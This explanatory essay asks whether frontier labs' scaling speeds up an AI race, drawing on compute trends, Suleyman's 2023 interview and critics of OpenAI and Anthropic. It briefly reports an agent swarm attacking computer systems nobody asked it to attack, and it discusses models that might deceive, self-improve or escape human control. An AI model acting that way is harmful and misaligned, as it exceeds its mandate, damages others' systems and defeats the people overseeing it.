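# Do frontier AI labs' own scaling efforts speed up a race that safety advocates want slowed?

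## Frontier scaling and the calls to slow it

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five of them held the most computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. All five pursue scaling, which means making models more capable by using more computation, data and money to train and run them. Several people who lead or work at these labs also say that the world needs more time before AI becomes able to do things like help a novice build a biological weapon or escape human control. Critics see a contradiction here, and some also think scaling does harm because each lab's growth pushes the others to hurry. Mustafa Suleyman faced questions about this in 2023, when he ran Inflection AI and was arguing for the "containment" of powerful technologies. By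 late 2026, critics focused mainly on Anthropic.

### From chips to capability

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of a vast number of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts text from an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the connections after errors so that later predictions improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in the field merely harness the intelligence this simple process produces. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

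All of this takes arithmetic, and "compute" is the quantity of arithmetic that a lab's specialised chips can supply. Researchers track pretraining by its loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Over many sizes of model, loss has fallen roughly as a power of compute:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss (leaving out the part of language that no model could predict), C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much again. A lab that wants steady gains from compute therefore has to keep multiplying it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such "scaling laws" now have over a decade of evidence behind them.

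Better data and better algorithms also contribute to progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different pairings of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by frontier-lab standards, so the split may differ at full scale. For the field as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

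Better techniques let a lab train a better model on the chips it already has, but labs keep buying chips because rivals can learn the same techniques. A competitor that has the same technique and several times the chips can train a better model still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of compute in frontier training runs at five times a year since 2020. Labs have achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and moving to better chips.

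Two of those methods, longer training runs and better chips, will not sustain the trend alone, so labs also have to buy more chips. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier labs to reach that limit around 2027. Chip performance per dollar rises by only 49 per cent a year. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute still raises training costs about 3.4 times a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 times.

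Labs need chips after training as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute used when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Paying customers compete for the same machines. An analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), estimates that the world's capacity to serve AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a lab has to commit long before it knows what its rivals will have.

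The amount of capability that a given number of chips yields may be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examines loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The loss figures alone do not show how much of this came from chips and how much from better methods. Amodei believes that the whole industry has sped up since the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. If he is right, chips contribute to progress in two ways, by training the next model and by running the AI that helps design it.

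### The largest clusters of late 2026

A cluster is a set of AI chips linked so that they can work on one training run. The nearest thing outsiders can measure is the data centre. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre. It measures their computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its figures at the end of November 2026 were as follows.

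| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

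For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures are rough. Epoch AI says in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about four in five power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An operator can also divide a site among several users and many smaller jobs, so a site's full capacity does not necessarily go to one training run.

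Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts that site's capital cost at $39.3 billion and projects that it will reach $72.9 billion by early 2028, when a further group of buildings should open. Abilene had cost about $31.2 billion by November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Colossus 2's estimated cost was $35.8 billion in August, when the site was about three quarters of its present size, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the cost will reach $58 billion in 2027.

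In September 2024 the largest site, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since summer 2024. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The labs' own spending on computing has also risen. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the big cloud and internet companies, which own much of the hardware, would make nearly $700 billion in AI capital investments this year, and that even this would not meet demand.

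The table also shows that a lab can scale without building its own data centers. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses part of a site that belongs to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Labs therefore often scale by contracting for computing capacity, which gives other companies a reason to build.

### What people want the time for

The best-known early demand for a slowdown is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer, with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree. More than 1,100 people signed within days, including Elon Musk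 and, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune, the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The count later passed 31,000, but the labs did not pause.

In 2025 the Institute gathered more than 130,000 signatures for a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In 2026 calls came from inside the industry too. Employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in September. Pacing limits how fast capability improves and lets training continue, whereas the 2023 letter set a ceiling on capability for a fixed period. Pachocki has since suggested limits tied partly to pretraining loss, which labs would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well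 enough. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The time gained by slowing down could go to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers spent it on alignment. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs, with employee-like access, to check that the work happens.

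Security is another concern. Amodei points to a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet, and defenders would need to be ready before then. Labs also have to protect their models from theft.

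The 2023 signatories wanted new regulators, an auditing system, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and rules on liability for harm. Legislatures take years to pass such measures, and Amodei judges that even those now under way lag at least a year behind the technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless or harmful while late ones leave people exposed. Slower frontier development would ease the dilemma, because evidence could accumulate before the next jump in capability. It would also allow time for public debate about jobs and about who should decide how far the technology goes.

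Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether extra time would have been useful in 2023. Amodei says that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, though it depends on how much today's models have in common with the dangerous ones to come. It is a weaker objection to other uses of the time, since regulators can hire staff and auditors can learn their trade before the worst risks appear. On regulation, Amodei replies that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. That is a reason not to write the rules early, but a much weaker reason not to build the institutions that would later have to write them.

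### Three questions that people run together

Critics of labs that warn about AI risk while scaling up their own models usually mix three questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

Whether a lab's scaling brings dangerous capabilities sooner depends on what would have happened without it, so the size of the lab's cluster is not enough to tell. When demand for chips exceeds supply, the chips that one lab declines will probably go to another buyer. The effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive then depends on who that buyer is, how well it would use the chips and how soon. However, a large customer may lead suppliers to build factories and power plants that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

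If a lab's scaling makes its rivals less careful, the evidence would be that competition leads them to shorten their safety tests, release models earlier or drop commitments. A lab can have this effect without advancing the frontier. If it matches the leader's best model, the leader may cut a month of testing from the next one. A lab could also make its rivals more careful. Anthropic's theory of a "race to the top" is that a successful, careful lab pulls its rivals towards safer practices.

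To judge whether a lab is inconsistent, we compare its words with its actions. A lab can consistently want everyone to slow down while declining to stop alone, just as a shopkeeper can support a law that closes all shops on Sundays and still open on Sundays until it passes. The shopkeeper would be inconsistent if he lobbied against the law in private, or if he opened on Sundays after promising to close regardless of the law. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a lab's next promise, but it doesn't show whether the lab's scaling speeds up the race.

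A lab can therefore be inconsistent without speeding up the race. Suppose a company well behind the leaders pledges to stop training larger models, then breaks the pledge and produces a model worse than those its competitors had a year ago. The company has deceived the public, but no rival reacts and no dangerous capability arrives any earlier.

A lab can also act consistently with its founders' stated beliefs and still do harm. Founders who have always said that faster progress is better might buy every chip they can and reach a dangerous capability eight months before anyone else would have. Cautious founders who have always held that careful people should stay at the frontier could do harm too, if their success persuades investors to double the budgets of less careful competitors.

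Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and his company, SpaceXAI, now owns the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2. That looks inconsistent, unless he changed his mind or thought a pause worthwhile only if every lab joined it. Whether Colossus 2 has brought dangerous capabilities closer is a separate question that depends on where its chips, which provide more than a million H100-equivalents of computing power, would have gone if SpaceXAI had not bought them.

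## The question put to Inflection AI in 2023

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and left its owner, Google, in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. His book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published in September 2023, warned that AI and synthetic biology could escape human control and called for ways to slow them. Inflection was then building what it described as the largest AI cluster in the world. In a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that tackle large global problems, Rob Wiblin raised both the warning and the cluster and asked Suleyman whether Inflection was making matters worse.

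### The plan in *The Coming Wave*

By "containment" Suleyman means keeping powerful technologies under meaningful human control and limiting their spread. He thinks the odds are poor. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave*, reckon that he spends about three quarters of it on reasons why containment is not possible. AI has too many uses, improves too quickly and spreads too cheaply. He insists that containment must be possible all the same, and ends with ten steps towards it, which begin with engineers inside the labs and widen until they take in the public:

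1. Technical safety: an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, a legal minimum for the share of research budgets that companies spend on safety, and a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: outside access to AI systems, and deliberate attacks on them to expose faults.
3. Choke points: ways to slow development while regulators and defenders catch up.
4. Makers: developers who build in controls from the start, and critics who learn to build.
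5. Businesses: company structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Government: states that develop technology themselves, license the most capable systems and tax capital more heavily.
7. Alliances: an agreement comparable to the nuclear treaties, with an international audit authority.
8. Culture: a habit of admitting failures and sharing the lessons quickly.
9. Movements: public pressure on companies and governments.
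10. Coherence: coordination, so that the other nine steps reinforce one another.

Most of these would make AI safer at whatever speed it develops, but using choke points would change the speed. Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips, six companies dominate cloud computing, and only a few labs and a small pool of experts can build the strongest models. Pressure at any of these points slows everyone downstream. Suleyman hopes only to slow the wave for some time and in some areas, but writes that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable".

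In an interview with the Financial Times, Suleyman said Washington should require every buyer of Nvidia's chips to accept at least the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023 (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'*). The companies, including Inflection, had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to reveal when content is AI-generated. Suleyman thought Congress had a "very low" chance of passing AI legislation, but that control of the chips would let the United States impose its rules on developers everywhere.

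The proposal was a weak way to slow scaling, though, because it set conditions for buying chips but didn't limit how many a company could buy. A lab that had already signed, as Inflection had, could keep growing at the same rate unless the further conditions, which he left open, included a limit. He also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, and in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* he said he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than act too late. But in the same interview he expected companies to be "welcoming government in" once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day, and by his own forecast Inflection would reach that size within 18 months.

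### Inflection's cluster and the hundredfold forecast

In June 2023 Inflection AI announced $1.3 billion of new funding from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt. The company had 40 employees and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia, the choke point in Suleyman's plan, was thus also one of his investors. The cluster had just over 3,500 chips that month, according to Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). Suleyman told Wiblin that 6,000 were now running and that all 22,000 would be running by December. He also said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, but at that rate it would have had about 14,000 at most by then.

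He also told Wiblin that Inflection, with the compute it had, would be training models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. The announced cluster was too small for that. Inflection put its peak speed at 22 × 10^18 operations a second, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A run 100 times larger would need 2 × 10^27:

2 × 10^27 ÷ (22 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 9 × 10^7 seconds, or almost three years

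That assumes every chip runs nonstop at peak speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, the run would take about seven years, and even a cruder estimate that doubled the chips' speed would put it at more than three. In six months at 40 per cent, Inflection could have used about seven times GPT-4's compute. That would have produced a very large model for 2023, but it is far short of a hundredfold increase in compute.

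Suleyman's forecast for the industry, that models would be 1,000 times larger within three years, was also too high if Epoch AI's trend is right. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute since 2020, which works out to about elevenfold in 18 months and 125-fold in three years. The hundredfold figure was a boast, so it is weak evidence of how much Inflection was accelerating AI. It could still have done some harm, because a rival who believed it might have hurried.

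### Wiblin's question and Suleyman's replies

Wiblin asked Suleyman whether it was possible "that your own actions are helping to speed up the race", a question several listeners had sent in. He pointed out that Suleyman had written of "buying time, slowing down, giving space for more work on the answers", and that Inflection might soon do a training run 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4's.

Suleyman didn't think so. He thought the main threat to stable states was proliferation, the spread of very powerful models to small groups and individuals. He considered concentrated power equally dangerous because it could lead to authoritarianism. But he did not think a training run of the size he was planning was dangerous in itself. He saw no evidence that models were about to escape, deceive people or rewrite their own goals, and he put such risks about a decade away.

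This addresses the danger of the run itself, but Wiblin had asked about speed. Suleyman's account of proliferation also weakens his argument. Earlier in the interview, he had predicted that open-source models would stay two to three years behind the frontier, and had noted that developers could now get GPT-3's abilities from a model about a hundredth of its size. If he is right, a lab that advances the frontier also brings forward the date when everyone else gets the same capability. Inflection could have this effect even if it kept its own models closed, because competitors learn from a successful model what is worth trying to reproduce.

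Suleyman next argued that the models would arrive with or without him. He said geopolitical rivalry and the open-source community's appetite for research pushed everyone to build them, so his staying out "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood" that somebody would. Wiblin then suggested a stronger version of the argument, that competitors paid little attention to Inflection and would not change their plans if it held back. Suleyman called this "absolutely right". But even if the models are inevitable, their arrival could still be sped up or delayed, and a plan for buying time aims only to delay it.

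Suleyman also said that as one of the seven companies at the White House, Inflection could put safety at the front of the discussion. More generally, he said, people who worry about safety have to build the technology, since researchers who cannot experiment with the latest models will always be a couple of years behind. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Inflection was not affecting its competitors. A company might influence officials without influencing rivals, but Suleyman gave no reason to expect that, and rivals could read the press release about the cluster too. Inflection got its White House invitation in July 2023, when it had only a few thousand chips running, so his argument supports having a company in the discussion much more than it supports building a cluster of 22,000 chips.

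His most specific reply was that Inflection was avoiding two capabilities. One was autonomy, which he defined as a model's ability to form its own goals, learn to use arbitrary tools and make decisions without human oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, which he described as a model updating its own code and retraining itself. He said Inflection was "not an AGI company", meaning that it was not pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of tasks), and that it was not trying to build a superintelligence either. Its product was Pi, a friendly chatbot that did not write code. He said that when developers needed to step back from autonomy or self-improvement, "then I will. And we should." He did not say how he would judge when that time had come, or name anyone outside Inflection who could decide it for him.

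In the interview, Suleyman conceded a conflict of interest over open models, but made no similar concession about the cluster, where his interest was at least as strong. He argued that developers should not go on releasing every new generation of frontier models openly, although he thought Meta's recent open release, Llama 2, had done no serious harm. He had raised large sums to build closed models, so he called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and hoped other people would make the argument too. The concession was fair, since limits on open models would protect a company like Inflection against competition from free models. Wiblin, who did not run an AI company, agreed with Suleyman's argument.

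Suleyman did follow his own advice on openness. He disclosed Inflection's chip count, urged Google DeepMind to publish the compute behind its Gemini model, and put audits of model size first among the rules he wanted governments to make compulsory. When Wiblin described Anthropic as reluctant to be the first to train or release a more powerful model, Suleyman replied that Anthropic was trying to be the first to train at scale. He said he would rather everyone be "straight about it". Disclosing compute would help a regulator, but each lab would also learn how much compute it had to match.

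### What Inflection built before it broke up

The next models were much smaller than the forecast. In November 2023 Inflection announced Inflection-2, which it had trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10^25 operations, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. In early March 2024 it followed with Inflection-2.5, which by the company's own account came close to the performance of GPT-4, then about a year old. Inflection was good at getting results from limited compute, but it never released a model that led the field.

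Later that March, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several other key researchers to run a new consumer AI unit (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Inflection had lasted about two years as a contender, and the White House commitments were eight months old.

Suleyman was therefore probably right that Inflection's training runs would not bring dangerous capabilities much closer, though partly because the company fell so far short of its plans. Inflection's effects on others are harder to measure. It gave Nvidia a large order and a reason to expect more, and it assembled a team that went on to build models at a much richer company. The break-up also exposed a weakness in the limits Suleyman had described. He had presented them as his chosen product direction for Inflection, which Microsoft had no obligation to adopt.

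### Superintelligence at Microsoft

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI originally barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation". In November 2025, after the companies renegotiated it, he announced a Microsoft AI team to work towards "humanist superintelligence", which he defined as very advanced AI that always serves people. In 2023 he had told Wiblin that he was not trying to build a superintelligence.

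Suleyman set limits on the new goal. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he described systems aimed at particular fields, such as medicine, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He also wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and reports that he was willing to give up some capability to keep people in control.

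Suleyman later changed his limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In 2023 he said that "we should" step back from it, and he named self-improvement as something that Inflection did not work on at all. Two years later, in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he said that future gains in performance would come from RSI, and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". However, *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, which summarises his interview with Semafor from the same week, lists the capacity to self-improve among the things that a humanist superintelligence cannot have. Perhaps he meant that AI may help researchers to improve the next model but must not improve itself unsupervised. That would be a sensible limit, but it differs from the one he described in 2023.

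His account of when to stop changed in a similar way. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. He treated containment and alignment as red lines for releasing superintelligent tools. Dataconomy adds that he expected models to set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously within five to ten years. Unlike the earlier promise, which kept a company away from certain research, this one allows the research and relies on Microsoft to notice in time that a system might escape, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

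Autonomy is a less clear case. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models from his unit in June 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a model for "agentic" coding. An agentic model carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Microsoft also offered customers reinforcement learning on records of their employees' work, so that a model could practise a company's procedures and learn them. Semafor reported Suleyman's view that a model would increasingly operate a person's software for them, checking in as it went. Pi could do none of this. These agents use tools and act with less supervision than a chatbot, but their users still set the goals, so they do not fit his 2023 definition of full autonomy. Microsoft still says that its systems must remain tools under human oversight. On balance, Suleyman has kept a limit on autonomy,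 but it now rules out considerably less.

### The rejected race

When Suleyman announced the superintelligence team, he wrote that Microsoft would "reject narratives about a race to AGI" and spoke instead of a wider human effort to improve people's lives. But he told Axios that week, "We are accelerationists". He also told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, was "totally right" that America should accelerate while avoiding harm.

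The question is whether Microsoft hurries because of its competitors, whatever Suleyman calls it. His essay describes "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem in which less safe versions of superintelligence might develop faster. This fairly describes a race and why a careful developer finds it hard to slow down. In June 2026 he told Semafor that Microsoft had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up", and promised customers a rapid increase in compute and capability over the next year. He expected the compute behind frontier models to grow a thousandfold over the next three years, the same forecast he made in 2023.

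One piece of evidence on the other side is that Microsoft has stayed behind the frontier, deliberately according to Suleyman. Windows Central reports that in April 2025 he described a strategy of playing "a very tight second", three to six months behind the leaders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that in December 2026 he put the gap at two or perhaps three months. A follower adds less to the frontier than a leader does. But both times his reason was the cost of being first, and a company that stays back to save money loses that reason once the price falls. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, suspects that Suleyman would rather be in front. Suleyman gave that some support when he told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team culture focused on "the absolute frontier".

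Suleyman's support for outside scrutiny has changed least. In 2023 he asked for audits of model size. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that in September 2026 Suleyman made a similar proposal, for top labs to coordinate on safety by disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. That month Microsoft also published a 37-page draft code of conduct on keeping AI under human control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, notes that the code is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. Its first years will therefore coincide with the thousandfold growth in compute that Suleyman now calls "baked into the system".

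## The case that a lab's scaling speeds up the race

Suleyman's best reply to Wiblin was that rivals paid little attention to Inflection. Critics of the frontier labs think a lab can speed up the whole field in several ways, some of which don't depend on its being large or in the lead. The most obvious way is to train the strongest model. A lab can also show its rivals what works, attract money and researchers to the field, frighten competitors into matching it, or make the race look respectable. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Several people who later founded Anthropic led OpenAI's scaling work until the end of 2020, which is one reason critics hold Anthropic partly responsible for what followed.

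### Larger models and what rivals learn from them

If a lab pays for a bigger training run than anyone else would have, the resulting capability exists earlier. GPT-3 is the clearest example. In 2019 Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips to OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI, reports that the field at the time considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some of Amodei's colleagues preferred smaller steps, which they thought would be more measured and predictable. He won the argument, and GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (adjustable connections), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

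By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, because a long lead would leave time to make the model safe. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks that Anthropic still follows a similar plan, in which it would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic will have sped up its rivals for years and gained a few weeks of safety work on its strongest model.

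Critics now make the same complaint about recursive self-improvement. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute notes that Claude writes over 90 per cent of its own code, according to Anthropic's share-offering documents, and cites METR's evidence that the company's progress has nearly doubled in speed. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of all the AI companies in this respect.

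A lab's success also shows rivals what a huge training run can achieve. Until then, researchers who want one have to persuade their managers to gamble on it. In January 2020, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that let any lab estimate how much a larger run would improve a model before paying for it. GPT-3 then showed that the improvement was useful. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into large language models after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety team, had already circulated a memo there in favour of scaling them.

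Other companies responded more slowly. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, proposed pooling the company's scattered computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources without success. The big Chinese technology companies treated language models as one line of research among several. GPT-3 convinced researchers well before it convinced the executives who controlled the budgets, so it is a weaker example of acceleration than critics tend to suggest. Rivals can also learn from a model more directly by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

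### Money, people and fear of falling behind

Frontier training is so expensive that its pace depends on what investors believe. In 2019 Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Bill Gates, the main sceptic, had not been impressed by OpenAI's video-game bot or its robotic hand. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about science. That April a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which swayed him just enough, Hao reports, for the deal to go through. OpenAI spent most of the money on Microsoft's computers, where it trained GPT-3, so one scaled-up model helped pay for a much larger one.

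The sums are now far greater. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering in November 2026 and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is more than ten times what the company spent on computing between July and September. These sales speed up the field as a whole only to the extent that the money came from people who would otherwise have invested in something other than AI. Some of the buyers would have put their money into OpenAI, Google or Nvidia instead, and their purchases only changed which company got to spend it.

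A lab's reputation for safety can also attract researchers who then make its models more capable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 largely out of a belief that its people were altruistic and cared about the risks. Zarkesh worked on teaching models to operate computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Carlsmith (2025), by contrast, describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* how he left a foundation that funds AI safety research to help design Claude's character, which is not scaling work.

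Work on safety can still speed up the race. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a way to train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts at a task. They wanted a method for giving AI goals that are hard to write down. Developers later used it to turn language models, which only continued a text, into assistants such as ChatGPT that followed instructions and that people would pay for.

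Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the standard example of competitive pressure. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind all the GPT models, and in April 2022 the company described PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. But Google was wary of offering the public a chatbot. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and in 2023 they merged the company's two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, which built the Gemini models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg put his company's full resources behind AI, and Chinese investors began funding very large models after seeing that customers wanted them.

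This is strong evidence that one lab can make others hurry, but weaker evidence that scaling does, because Google was responding to a popular product and already had a larger model of its own. OpenAI may have been responding to pressure too. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that its leaders rushed ChatGPT out after hearing rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which Anthropic had not released. If the report is right, even a lab that holds its model back can hurry a competitor, provided the competitor hears about it.

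### How a careful lab makes the race respectable

Frontier AI companies need engineers willing to build something that many experts consider dangerous, and governments willing to allow it. Critics argue that a lab with a reputation for safety makes both easier to get. An engineer who would refuse to work for a reckless company may accept an offer from a careful one. Officials may conclude that the risks are being managed well, and people who would otherwise protest against the lab may apply to work there.

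There is good evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety has won it support among people who worry about AI risk. 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at Anthropic to talented engineers, although the organisation exists partly to help people reduce such risks. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research. It is much harder to show that the company's reputation has made governments more relaxed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its views might bring on "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so this doesn't prove that the reputation hurts the company more than it helps, but it counts against the idea that talk of safety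 is simply good for business.

The argument holds even if everyone involved is sincere. A sincere lab can keep its most conscientious staff for years, while one that only pretended to care about safety would probably lose them once they found out. Critics think this makes a sincere lab more effective at drawing careful people into the race.

### Three labs founded out of worry

Some critics go further and argue that people who feared advanced AI did much to start the race. Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Suleyman and Demis Hassabis in 2010, and said the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis had met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known pessimist about AI, had helped to found. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

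OpenAI began as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. Five years later Amodei and a group of colleagues fell out with OpenAI's leaders and left to start Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. Altman has partly endorsed this reading of the history, writing in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by helping DeepMind find funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

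The founders' fears were probably genuine. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is a persuasive reply to cynics who think the warnings are a marketing trick, but it also supports the critics' account of the race. Each group of founders feared AI, distrusted whoever was ahead, and concluded that it had to build the technology itself, which gave the existing labs another competitor.

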